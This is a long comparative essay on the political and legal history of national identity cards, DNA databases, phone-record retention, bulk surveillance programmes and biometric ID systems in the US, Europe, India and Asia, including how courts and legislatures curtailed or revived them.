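Days after the attacks of September 2001, a Pew poll found 70 per cent of Americans in favour of a national identity card that people would have to carry and show to the police. About a year later, support was closer to 60 per cent. But the law Congress passed in 2002 to create the Department of Homeland Security stated that nothing in it authorised a national identification system or card.

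Americans used state driving licences as identity documents, and several of the September 11 hijackers had obtained state licences or identity cards. When Canadian MPs visited Washington in 2003, a witness told them that better licences and shared state data were creating what amounted to a national card. Congress took that route in 2005. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, introduced the REAL ID bill that January to keep licences from terrorists and illegal immigrants. The House passed it by 261 votes to 161. House leaders then attached it to an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and for tsunami relief. The Senate approved the package unanimously without voting separately on the licence rules.

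REAL ID forbids federal agencies to accept a state licence for purposes such as boarding an aircraft or entering a federal building unless the state has met federal standards, but it does not require anyone to hold a card. The standards require states to check each applicant's birth record, Social Security number and legal status, keep copies of the documents, and share licence data with one another.

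Congress left the states to pay most of the cost of REAL ID. State associations estimated that cost at $11 billion, about a hundred times what congressional budget officials had expected. In January 2007 Maine's legislature voted not to take part, with only four members opposed, and within about two years roughly half the states had passed laws or resolutions against REAL ID. Republicans objected to federal control, and Democrats objected to the threat to privacy. In 2009 senators proposed a milder replacement called PASS ID, but it failed.

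The US government never repealed the REAL ID Act or fully enforced it. It moved the first deadline from May 2008 to 2009, then to 2011 and 2013. After argument failed, officials got the remaining states to comply by threatening to turn away their air travellers. Maine lifted its ban in 2017, and all fifty states had complied by September 2020. The government postponed enforcement three more times because of the pandemic and long queues at licensing offices.

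Airport officers began enforcing the rule on 7 May 2025, when about four in five passengers were already showing acceptable documents. The others could still fly after extra checks, which have cost them $45 since February 2026. Other agencies have until May 2027 to enforce the rule. Secure photo licences checked against central records were feasible before Congress mandated them in 2005. States obstructed the rule from 2007, and it took effect nationwide in 2025, twenty years after the law passed.

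### A shared political culture

One explanation for these outcomes is that English-speaking democracies share a distrust of identity cards. Australia's joint committee noted in 1986 that every common-law country (one whose legal system descends from England's) had rejected them, and Davies calls this crucial to the debate. The Canadian MPs heard the same argument in London and thought their travels on the continent confirmed it. Davies adds that New Zealand abandoned a "Kiwi Card" and that Ireland gave up a planned number and card in the late 1980s.

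Polls found 57 to 80 per cent support for identity cards at the outset, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the public disliked them on principle. Britain and Australia had also used identity cards during the Second World War. Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Cyprus inherited English law and have identity cards, but they are limited evidence against an explanation based on legal tradition, because colonial governments introduced several of those cards and only Cyprus has long been a democracy.

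The continental comparison has a similar weakness, because Germany, Spain and Italy inherited their cards from dictatorships. The Italian privacy commissioner told the Canadian MPs that almost nobody used the space on the Italian card for a voluntary fingerprint. Italians accepted the card they had grown up with but resisted a new demand. Culture may still matter once a campaign begins, because opponents can appeal to it. A Labor backbencher called the Australia Card "un-Australian", an appeal that would work poorly in a country where everyone has carried a card since the 1930s.

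### Details, costs and campaigns

Davies offers another explanation, that public debate passes through stages. People first think of the card as a convenience, then notice the risk of losing it or of officials misusing it, and finally consider the register behind it. Support falls along the way. Australia and Britain fit this pattern, though Davies and Clarke both campaigned against the Australia Card and had reason to think that explaining the card to people had defeated it.

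In Australia, details of the plan do not seem to have been enough to turn opinion. The joint committee had set out the objections by May 1986 and the bill was public later that year, yet almost nobody came to the June 1987 rally. Opinion turned only after well-known people had joined the campaign and the election had made the card likely to become law. In Britain, support fell as costs rose, but it never collapsed as it had in Australia, and the scheme ended because the government lost an election. Canadians had no details to react to. In their survey, people who had just answered questions about biometrics were more favourable, which suggests that what people hear matters more than how much they hear.

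Falling support made these cards easier to cancel, but each plan also needed a government that would stay in power until opposition faded. Britain's cards first went on public sale more than seven years after Blunkett's consultation, and Australia's Access Card needed at least two years of registration after an election that its sponsors lost. REAL ID was different because it would remain law, even if repeatedly postponed, unless Congress passed a new act to abandon it. Presidents of both parties postponed it, and the states that had refused to comply gradually issued the licences.

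## DNA databases and the retention of phone records, 1995–2026

When Parliament scrapped Britain's identity card register in 2010, the police already held DNA profiles of more than five million people, many of whom had never been convicted. A 2006 European directive had also required phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. Neither system required people to apply for a card or fill in a form, and the limits later placed on both came mainly from courts rather than voters.

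### How a DNA profile identifies someone

Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, produced the first genetic fingerprint in 1984, according to yourgenome's *The UK National DNA Database*. Police first used the method in a murder inquiry in 1986, after two girls were killed in Leicestershire. It cleared a teenager who had confessed to one of the murders. The next year police asked about 5,000 local men for samples, and they caught the killer, who had persuaded a colleague to give blood in his place.

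A DNA profile records how many times a short sequence repeats at each of only a few places in a person's DNA. The number of repeats varies from person to person. British laboratories counted repeats at six places at first, and at ten from 1999. Everyone inherits one copy of each sequence from each parent, so ten places give 20 numbers, and a test for sex adds two letters. The physical sample is far more revealing because it holds all of a person's genetic information, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2012).

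If two unrelated people have a one in ten chance of sharing the same pair of numbers at each place, their chance of matching at all ten places is one in ten billion. British prosecutors quoted a more cautious figure of one in a billion. At that rate, a search of seven million profiles has a 0.7 per cent chance of matching an innocent person by coincidence. But a damaged sample from a crime scene may yield numbers at only five places. The chance that a stranger matches is then one in 100,000, and the same search would produce about 70 coincidental matches. Adding people to a database helps police solve more crimes, but it also brings more innocent people under suspicion when the DNA evidence is poor.

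### Britain's database and the Marper judgment

Britain opened the first national DNA database in April 1995. At first the police had to destroy the sample and profile of anyone who was acquitted. Parliament let them keep both from 2001, and from April 2004 they could take DNA from anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, a category that covers nearly every crime that can lead to prison. They added 488,519 profiles in 2002–03. In 2006–07 they added 722,475 and, under a procedure reserved for exceptional cases, deleted 115.

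Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. One, known in court as S, was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and he was acquitted. The other, Michael Marper, faced a harassment charge that prosecutors dropped after he and his partner reconciled. British courts up to the House of Lords let the police keep their fingerprints and DNA. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, on 4 December 2008, all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping this data violated the right to private life.

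The judges objected that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate". It applied to suspects of any age and to minor as well as serious offences, it had no time limit, and people who had been cleared had little chance of getting their data removed. No other country in the Council of Europe, which oversees the court, had such a broad power. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if they had been charged with violent or sexual crimes, and initially for three years. The judges did not question the database itself or the keeping of convicted people's profiles.

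The Labour government responded with a law allowing police to keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. The coalition that took office in May 2010 never brought it into force and passed the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* instead. Police must now delete the profile of most people they arrest but do not convict. If the charge was a serious violent or sexual offence, they can keep it for three years, and a court can add two more. According to Knowledge Hub's *DNA and Fingerprint Provisions*, they must destroy the physical sample within six months unless they need it as evidence. The act also created a commissioner to oversee the new rules, and the commissioner's first report describes the change (Biometrics Commissioner, 2014).

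The government destroyed about 7,753,000 samples between December 2012 and September 2013. In October 2013 a Home Office minister, Brokenshire (2013), told Parliament in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* that officials had also deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records of innocent people. The fuller statement in Parallel Parliament's *DNA and Fingerprint Databases* (2013) adds that 480,000 of the profiles had come from children. The new rules took effect on 31 October 2013, almost five years after the judgment. In 2022 the Council of Europe was still monitoring how Britain had carried out the judgment, partly because Northern Ireland had not brought its own rules into force.

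The deletions removed about a quarter of the database. By March 2024 it held 7,226,795 profiles of people, slightly more than before the purge, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*. About 17 per cent were duplicates, which leaves around six million people, or one in eleven of the population. Police deleted 146,080 profiles that year, compared with no more than about 500 in any year before the act. *Was this an ending*, a historical study of the purge, argues that stricter erasure helped to secure the database's future "for the moment at least". The numbers fit that argument, since the database lost the profiles that were hardest to defend and has since returned to its earlier size by adding others.

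DNA profiling was feasible in 1986, and Britain had a national database operating nine years later, in 1995. In 2001 Parliament allowed the police to keep the profiles of unconvicted people, and in 2012 it largely reversed that.

### Other countries, and proposals to profile everyone

New Zealand's database followed in 1996, the Netherlands' in 1997, and Germany's and the United States' in 1998. Canada's started in 2000, according to the RCMP's *The National DNA Data Bank of Canada Annual Report 2024/2025*. Ireland's did not start until 2015. Italy passed its law in 2009 but had no regulations for running the database until 2016, so its lag was about 30 years. Most of these countries set time limits or restricted the database to serious crimes, and none dismantled its database.

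American courts gave police more latitude than the European court did over people who had only been arrested. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that police could take DNA from people they arrested for serious offences. The majority compared this to fingerprinting. However, Maryland had to destroy the sample if the case ended without a conviction, so the law the Court upheld was closer to Britain's new rules than to its old ones.

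Proposals to profile a whole population have failed. In 2005 Portugal's new government planned a DNA database of all citizens, but the law it passed in 2008 covered mainly convicted offenders, volunteers and missing persons. In 2007 the British judge Stephen Sedley suggested profiling every resident and visitor, partly because a database built from arrests contained a disproportionate number of Black men, but ministers declined to propose it. Kuwait, which was not a democracy, passed a law requiring universal profiling in 2015, and its constitutional court struck it down two years later.

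American police have since found a way to identify people who never gave a DNA sample to anyone, by finding their relatives in genealogy databases. In 2018 investigators in California uploaded a serial killer's DNA to a genealogy website, found distant cousins and traced their family trees to a former police officer. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a genealogy database of 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative of about 60 per cent of Americans of European descent. These searches are slow and depend on what genealogy companies allow. A universal police DNA database was feasible from 1995. Portugal's government proposed one in 2005 and abandoned it by 2008, which makes Portugal a blocked case.

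### What phone records reveal without the calls

A phone record shows who called whom, when and for how long. A mobile phone record also shows which mast carried the call, and so roughly where the caller was. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford University published what they could infer from such records, which they had collected from volunteers. One volunteer had a long call from a cardiology practice, short calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers correctly inferred the volunteer's heart condition without hearing the calls.

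Phone location records are hard to anonymise. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million people and found that knowing where a person was at four times was enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The German politician Malte Spitz obtained six months of his own records, and a newspaper used the 35,830 entries to map his travels.

An internet provider gives each connection an IP address, a number that websites can see, and often changes the address or shares it among many customers. A website can give police the address used to upload an illegal image, but only the provider can tell them whose connection had that address at the time. If the provider has deleted its log, police usually cannot trace the upload any further.

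Governments could store and search call records on a large scale by 1992 at the latest. That year the US Drug Enforcement Administration began secretly collecting records of Americans' calls abroad, eventually covering calls to as many as 116 countries.

### The European directive and the laws that outlived it

The European Commission proposed compulsory retention in September 2005, two months after the London bombings, and the European Parliament approved it that December. The directive, adopted in March 2006, required every member state to make companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers for six months to two years. It did not cover the content of calls or messages.

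On 8 April 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no rules on who could access the data or whether a court had to approve. The court also found no justification for the storage period.

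The annulment removed the duty to have a retention law but did not repeal the national laws. Britain passed an emergency act that July, a week after publishing the bill. In 2016 Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which kept retention. Weeks later, in December, the Court of Justice ruled in a case from Britain and Sweden that EU law forbade general retention even under national legislation. Ministers later limited police access to the records to cases of serious crime and required independent approval of requests.

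Later rulings widened the exceptions. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security, and general storage of IP addresses to fight serious crime. In 2021 France's highest administrative court used the national security exception to keep the French system in place, but required the government to review its threat assessment at least once a year. In 2024 the Court of Justice allowed states to store IP addresses for investigating any offence, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data.

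Belgium's constitutional court struck down the country's retention laws in 2015 and 2021, and parliament passed a new one each time. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that it reject several rules in the 2022 law, partly because they let companies decide what to keep and for how long. But according to the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he also proposed extending the reasoning about separate storage to all traffic and location data. If the judges agree, Belgium will lose parts of its third law, but every member state will gain a legal way to require general retention, which the judgments of 2014 and 2016 seemed to have ruled out.

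General retention of phone records was feasible by 1992. The EU mandated it in 2006, but the EU's court annulled the mandate in 2014. Austria's constitutional court struck down the country's retention law in June 2014, and a Dutch court suspended the Netherlands' law in March 2015. Neither country had restored general retention by 2025, when the European Commission began consulting on new EU-wide rules.

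### Germany's third attempt

Germany's first retention law took effect in 2008 and required companies to keep phone and internet records for six months. About 35,000 people joined a constitutional complaint against it. On 2 March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law and ordered companies to delete what they had stored. The judges held that retention could be lawful with stricter security and narrower access, drawing on the right to control one's own data that the court had recognised in the census case.

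A second German law, passed in 2015, cut the retention period to ten weeks for most records and four weeks for location data. Companies were due to start storing the records in July 2017. Days earlier, a court in Münster ruled that one internet provider did not have to comply because the law conflicted with EU law, and the regulator then stopped enforcing it against all companies. The EU's Court of Justice agreed with the provider in 2022.

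Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, proposed compulsory storage of IP addresses in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Mindestspeicherung von IP-Adressen* (2024), but the bill had not become law before the federal election of February 2025. The new government's justice ministry published its own draft that December. In *BDK begrüßt Gesetzentwurf zur IP-Adressenspeicherung* (2025), the detectives' association, Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, welcomed the ministry's draft after "eight years" without working rules.

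The German cabinet adopted the bill on 22 April 2026. Internet providers would have to store IP addresses for three months, along with the details needed to trace each one to a customer. Police could also order a company to preserve other records in a specific case (Gleiss Lutz, *German Government's draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*). The bill is much narrower than the earlier laws because it would not require companies to store records of whom people call or where they are. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, called the approach right in principle but wanted changes, mindful that two earlier attempts had failed.

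The weakest point of the German government's plan is the three-month storage period. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from Piratenpartei Deutschland, a small party that opposes retention, cites the federal police's analysis of some 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. With 14 days of storage, investigators could have traced about 85% of the cases to a connection, and with 26 days about 90%. Extending storage from 26 days to three months could therefore help with at most the remaining 10%. The police reasonably caution that these figures may not hold for other crimes, where reports can arrive later, but the government has not published comparable figures for those crimes and does not plan a separate evaluation.

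Experts were sharply divided over the IP address storage bill at a hearing of the Bundestag's legal committee on 7 October, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The bill was still before parliament in mid-November. Meanwhile German police have relied more heavily on other records. Automated queries to identify the holder of a phone number reached 35.11 million in 2025, about double the number five years earlier. These figures come from the regulator's statistics, as cited in a question from the far-right AfD party that is reprinted in Bundesregierung's *Rekordwerte bei der Bestandsdatenauskunft* (2026).

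Retaining phone records was feasible in Germany by 1992 and in operation in 2008, 16 years later. The Constitutional Court struck down the practice in 2010, parliament revived it in 2015, courts blocked the new version in 2017, and a third attempt has been before parliament since June 2026.

### Australia

Australia has no national bill of rights that would allow a similar challenge. Its parliament passed a retention law in March 2015, eleven months after the EU court annulled the directive. Companies must keep phone and internet connection records for two years, and about twenty police and security agencies can read them without a warrant unless they are trying to identify a journalist's source. Dozens of other bodies, including local councils, obtained records through an older telecommunications law. A parliamentary committee recommended ending this access in 2020.

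General retention of phone records was feasible by 1992. Australia mandated it in 2015 and required companies to comply fully by April 2017, 25 years later. The law remains in force.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral, to develop a system called Total Information Awareness. The system was meant to combine records of travel, purchases, phone calls and much else, then search them for patterns typical of people preparing an attack.

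Such searches are unreliable when the people sought are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 290 million Americans were plotting attacks, and that the software classified people correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would flag 990 plotters and about 2.9 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 2,900 would be a plotter. Real software would have done much worse, because nobody had enough examples of terrorist planning to know which patterns to look for.

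Newspapers began covering the project in November 2002. In February 2003 Congress adopted a proposal by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, that barred its use on Americans without congressional approval. That summer senators revealed a related project, an online market for bets on events such as assassinations, and Poindexter resigned. In September Congress passed a law closing the office, but a classified part of it let some of the office's tools continue for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that two of them had moved, under new names, to a research body at the National Security Agency (NSA). Total Information Awareness had no feasible year, because nobody had put a system of this kind into real operation. The Pentagon proposed it in 2002, Congress blocked it in 2003, and parts of it survived as a substitute.

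### The end of bulk call records in the United States

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government considered all call records relevant, because any of them might turn out to matter.

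The NSA kept the phone records for five years. An analyst who suspected a number could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 40 contacts, the third step alone could reach 64,000 people (40³). In 2012 analysts started these searches from fewer than 300 numbers.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case where the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection, but allowed it to continue while Congress debated the law. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June, and bulk collection ended that November.

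Under the new act phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each target. It could collect only the call records of the target and of the target's direct contacts, but it still received 151 million records from 42 targets in 2016. In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected since 2015. It stopped using the power early in 2019, and the law lapsed in March 2020. The watchdog calculated that the replacement had cost $100 million and twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

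Bulk collection of domestic call records was feasible in the United States by 1992. A presidential order mandated it in 2001, and Congress ended it in 2015. The narrower program that replaced it ended in 2019.

### Foreign-intelligence surveillance in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a more productive power, has been harder to restrict. Passed in 2008, it lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies without individual warrants. The data includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for those Americans by name. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 vote. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the government attributes more than 60 per cent of the items in the president's daily intelligence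 briefing to Section 702. This figure shows how much analysts use the data but doesn't measure how much they would miss without it.

Section 702 expired for the first time in June 2026. On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a mortgage agency, as acting head of the intelligence services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the expiry in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026).

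Congress mandated Section 702 in 2008, and the programme has operated ever since. Its legal basis lapsed in June 2026, and renewal is undecided. Collection has continued because a court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its latest approval remains valid until 17 March 2027 even without the law, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Phone and internet companies must still comply. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden, who led the vote against Total Information Awareness in 2003, is among those insisting on a warrant requirement.

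### How often a court defeat ended a practice

Between 2008 and 2021, national and supranational courts made ten rulings against DNA or phone-record retention in seven countries. This count excludes the annulment of the EU directive, because its effects appear in the national cases.

| What happened after the ruling | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The practice ended and had not returned by 2025 | Austria 2014, Netherlands 2015, United States 2015 | 3 |
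| The practice stopped, then the government passed or proposed a new law | Germany 2010 and 2017, Belgium 2015 and 2021 | 4 |
| The practice continued under narrower rules | Britain 2008 (DNA) and 2016 (phone records), France 2021 | 3 |

Court defeats ended the practice in three of the ten cases. The results were similar in smaller European countries. Romania, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria passed new phone-record laws after their courts struck down the first ones, but Slovenia did not. The ten cases are not independent, because eight concern phone records in the EU and most of those depend on the same few judgments. In the American case, the practice ended as much because of Congress as because of the court, which had not ordered the collection to stop.

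The revived laws were usually narrower. Germany first required six months' storage of everyone's phone and internet records, then ten weeks', and a later bill proposed storing only IP addresses. Britain used to keep arrested people's DNA indefinitely but now deletes most of it when a case ends without a conviction. A forecaster who counts only whether a practice survived would miss this narrowing.

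## National biometric identity systems, 1996–2026

Between 1998 and 2024, courts in the Philippines, Taiwan, France, India, Jamaica and the European Union struck down all or part of national identity systems that record people's fingerprints, faces or irises. Governments later restored something similar in all of these places except Taiwan.

### How the systems work

To enrol someone, an official records their name, birth date and address and scans parts of their body. India scans all ten fingers, both irises and the face. Software reduces each fingerprint to a template, a list of the points where the ridges end or fork, and compares it with the templates of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets a number. The check makes it hard for one person to get two numbers, but it can't verify the name.

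The search for duplicates gets harder as the register grows. In 2012, India's identity authority reported that with 84 million people on file, about 1 new applicant in 1,750 wrongly matched somebody else, which is about one error in 150 billion comparisons. If errors grew in proportion to the register, about 1 applicant in 110 would wrongly match someone once it held 1.3 billion people, and staff would have to check those matches by eye. Better software may have lowered the error rate since then.

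Later checks, called authentication, are simpler. A scanner in a shop or office sends a number and a fingerprint, and a computer compares the print with the one record under that number. The check seldom accepts the wrong person, but it can reject people with worn fingerprints. A card can also store the prints on a chip, with no central file. Checking a print against the chip confirms that the bearer is the card's rightful holder, but it can't detect that someone has enrolled twice under different names.

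Enrolment can be optional in law but hard to avoid, because other rules may require an identity number to get rations or file a tax return. Each ministry decides for itself whether to require the number, and as more people enrol, refusing other proof of identity inconveniences fewer people. Fingerprint checks for duplicates were feasible by 1991, when Los Angeles County began using them on welfare claimants.

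### India

India's system, Aadhaar, began without a law. A government order created the identity authority in January 2009, and the authority issued its first numbers in September 2010. In December 2011 a parliamentary committee rejected the bill to authorise the scheme, but enrolment continued. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number, yet officials kept asking for it. By the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, nearly a billion people had enrolled. The government classed the act as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block.

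On 26 September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four judges to one, after the second-longest hearing in Indian legal history (Global Voices, *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld*, 2018). The government could require an Aadhaar number for welfare schemes paid for from central funds (BloombergQuint, *Aadhaar*) and for tax returns, but banks, phone companies and schools could not require one. The court also cut the time that the authority could keep records of each identity check from five years to six months (Supreme Court Observer, *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*). The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, wrote that Aadhaar "violates informational privacy and data protection" (IndiaSpend, *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar*).

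According to The Citizen's *SC Aadhaar Verdict*, the leading judgment put Aadhaar's failure rate at 0.232 per cent and reasoned that dismantling such a large scheme would disturb the people already enrolled. Among 1.3 billion people, that rate would mean about three million failures.

In an experiment covering some 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring authentication for subsidised food did not at first reduce the amount that went missing. The requirement cut benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Losses fell when officials later used the new records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, but genuine recipients also got less.

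Private companies in India regained access to Aadhaar within six months of losing it. An emergency order in March 2019, and later an act, let banks and phone companies check customers' Aadhaar numbers with their consent. About 1.3 billion people, including nearly all adults, held a number in 2025.

India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, was feasible by 1991 and began operating in 2010. It was in nationwide use when Parliament mandated it in 2016, a lag of 25 years from feasibility. The Supreme Court restricted it in 2018. V-Dem's 2021 report dated India's change from democracy to electoral autocracy to 2019, but its 2024 report moved the date back to 2018. The launch of Aadhaar and the 2016 act therefore count as democratic decisions, the 2018 ruling is a doubtful case, and later measures are excluded from the count.

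### The Philippines and Jamaica

In 1996, President Fidel Ramos of the Philippines tried to create a national identification system without legislation. His *Administrative Order No. 308* told government agencies to build a computerised system for identifying people who sought basic services. Senator Blas Ople sued, and in *Blas F. Ople vs. Ruben D. Torres* (1998), a narrow majority of the Supreme Court held that only Congress could create such a system. The majority also found that the order violated the right to privacy because it did not specify which biometrics officials could collect or limit how they could use them.

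In 2005 a later president issued a narrower order that put existing government cards into a common format, and the Supreme Court upheld it the next year. Congress passed a law for a full biometric system in 2018, and about 90 million people had registered by 2024. Rodrigo Duterte signed the law, and V-Dem rated the Philippines an electoral autocracy for part of his presidency, so the revival may not count as democratic. The Philippine system was feasible by 1991, proposed in 1996, blocked in 1998, mandated in 2018 and operating from 2020.

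Jamaica's Parliament passed a national ID law in November 2017, with 268 amendments, while the opposition was absent (Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019)). The law made failure to register a crime, according to Digital Watch's *Supreme Court declares Jamaica Digital ID unconstitutional*, and people would have needed the ID card to use government services.

Compulsory registration was feasible in Jamaica by 1991, but Parliament did not mandate it until 2017. In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica*, three Supreme Court judges unanimously struck down the whole act on 12 April 2019, before anyone had to register. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes relied heavily on Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case. Much the same argument therefore succeeded in Jamaica, where nobody had enrolled, after failing in India, where over a billion people had. The criminal penalty also made Jamaica's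 act easier to attack. In 2021 Parliament passed a new act that made registration voluntary.

### Taiwan

Taiwan had a compulsory identity card when its legislature voted in 1997 to require fingerprints from applicants. The interior ministry did not enforce the requirement for eight years, despite repeated censure from a government watchdog, according to the Taipei Times (2005). By the time the ministry was ready to begin, in July 2005, the cabinet had asked the legislature to drop the requirement. The legislature did not act in time, so 85 legislators, led by the future president Lai Ching-te, challenged the law in the constitutional court.

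Taiwan's Constitutional Court suspended a fingerprint requirement for national identity cards in June 2005 and struck it down in September. The court held in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603* that the state could not withhold a card people needed in daily life because they refused to give fingerprints. The law had not stated any purpose for collecting them. Officials suggested that fingerprints would help identify unconscious people and corpses, but the court thought this did not justify keeping everyone's fingerprints on file. It left open a new law with a compelling purpose and proper safeguards. Four months earlier, South Korea's constitutional court had upheld the fingerprinting of all adults, a practice that began under a dictatorship.

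Taiwan's government later planned a chip card without fingerprints. Critics feared that it would record where people used it and that Chinese hackers would access the data. In January 2021 the government suspended the plan and promised to pass legislation first. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights counts this among the gains of its lawsuit against the card. Compulsory fingerprinting was feasible by 1991, mandated in 1997 and blocked in 2005, and has not returned. The chip card was feasible by 2001 and blocked in 2021.

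### Japan

Japan linked its municipal population registers in August 2002 in a network called Juki Net, which gave every resident an 11-digit number but held no biometrics. A few municipalities refused to connect. In 2006 a high court in Osaka ruled for residents who wanted to be left out, but the Supreme Court upheld the network in 2008, partly because it considered names, addresses and birth dates not especially sensitive. Only about one in twenty residents got the optional card.

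A 2013 law in Japan created My Number, an identification number for tax, social security and disaster relief, which officials began using in January 2016. The accompanying card is voluntary and stores the holder's photograph on a chip. About 15 per cent of people had one in early 2020 and nearly 80 per cent in 2025. In between, the government offered shopping points worth up to 20,000 yen and moved health insurance onto the card. At a clinic, a card reader compares the patient's face with the stored photograph, or the patient types a PIN.

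A central population register was feasible in 1968, and Japan had one in operation in 2002, 34 years later. Japan mandated its My Number identification system in 2013 and has operated it since 2016. In 2023 officials admitted that insurers had linked more than 7,000 people's My Number cards to somebody else's records, but kept to the timetable for ending the old health insurance cards. Insurers stopped issuing the old cards in December 2024, and the last ones expired a year later. People without a My Number card receive a paper certificate instead, so they keep their cover and the My Number card is still optional in law.

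### France

In March 2012 the French parliament approved a central file of the fingerprints and photographs of nearly everyone with an identity card or passport. The Senate had wanted a "weak link" between people and their prints, which would have let officials check whether a print matched a claimed name but not identify someone from a print alone. The Assemblée nationale rejected an amendment containing the Senate's text.

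In *Décision n° 2012-652 DC* (2012), France's constitutional court struck down a national biometric file because it would have covered almost the whole population and the police could have searched it. The court accepted that a file could help prevent fraud, but it also noted that people leave fingerprints behind without meaning to.

On 28 October 2016, the French government created a file similar to the one in the 2012 law by adding identity cards to an existing passport database called TES. It did so by decree, without needing a vote in parliament. The Conseil national du numérique (2017), an official advisory body, expected the file to grow from about 15 million people to 60 million. The CNIL, the data protection authority, had asked why officials had not studied safer designs, such as keeping fingerprints only on a chip. Unlike the 2012 law, the decree did not let anyone search the file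 by fingerprint or face. The highest administrative court upheld the decree in 2018.

*Observations complémentaires* (2025), a filing to the CNIL by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, describes another way police have used the identity card file. To identify a suspect who had refused to be fingerprinted and photographed, officers noted five names on a letterbox, requested the files of three of those people, and matched one photograph with video from the police station. Criminal procedure law lets investigators request such files, but the group argues that the decree does not allow this use. The method replaces, on a small scale, the search that the constitutional court had ruled out.

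In April 2026 hackers stole account data on 11 to 12 million people from the agency that issues French identity documents. The list of stolen data published by the human rights league LDH (2026) includes names, birth dates and email addresses, but no fingerprints. The French biometric file was feasible by 1991, mandated and blocked in March 2012, and revived by decree in 2016. It remains in operation.

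### Fingerprints on European identity cards

Since August 2021, EU member states that issue identity cards have had to put a facial image and two fingerprints on the chip. Detlev Sieber, a German campaigner, applied for a card without fingerprints and sued when the city of Wiesbaden refused. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the requirement limited privacy but was justified as a way to prevent forgery and identity theft (*The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints is compatible*, 2024). The court annulled the regulation only because the EU had used the wrong legislative procedure, and kept it in force until the end of 2026 so that governments could pass it again.

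Campaigners hoped that a new vote would reopen the argument over mandatory fingerprints (EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation* (2024)). The correct procedure required all the participating governments to agree, so any one of them could have blocked the measure, but it limited the European Parliament to giving an opinion. The governments agreed on *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) 18 months before the grace period was due to end. Cards without the chip will stop being valid by August 2031 at the latest, except for those of some older holders.

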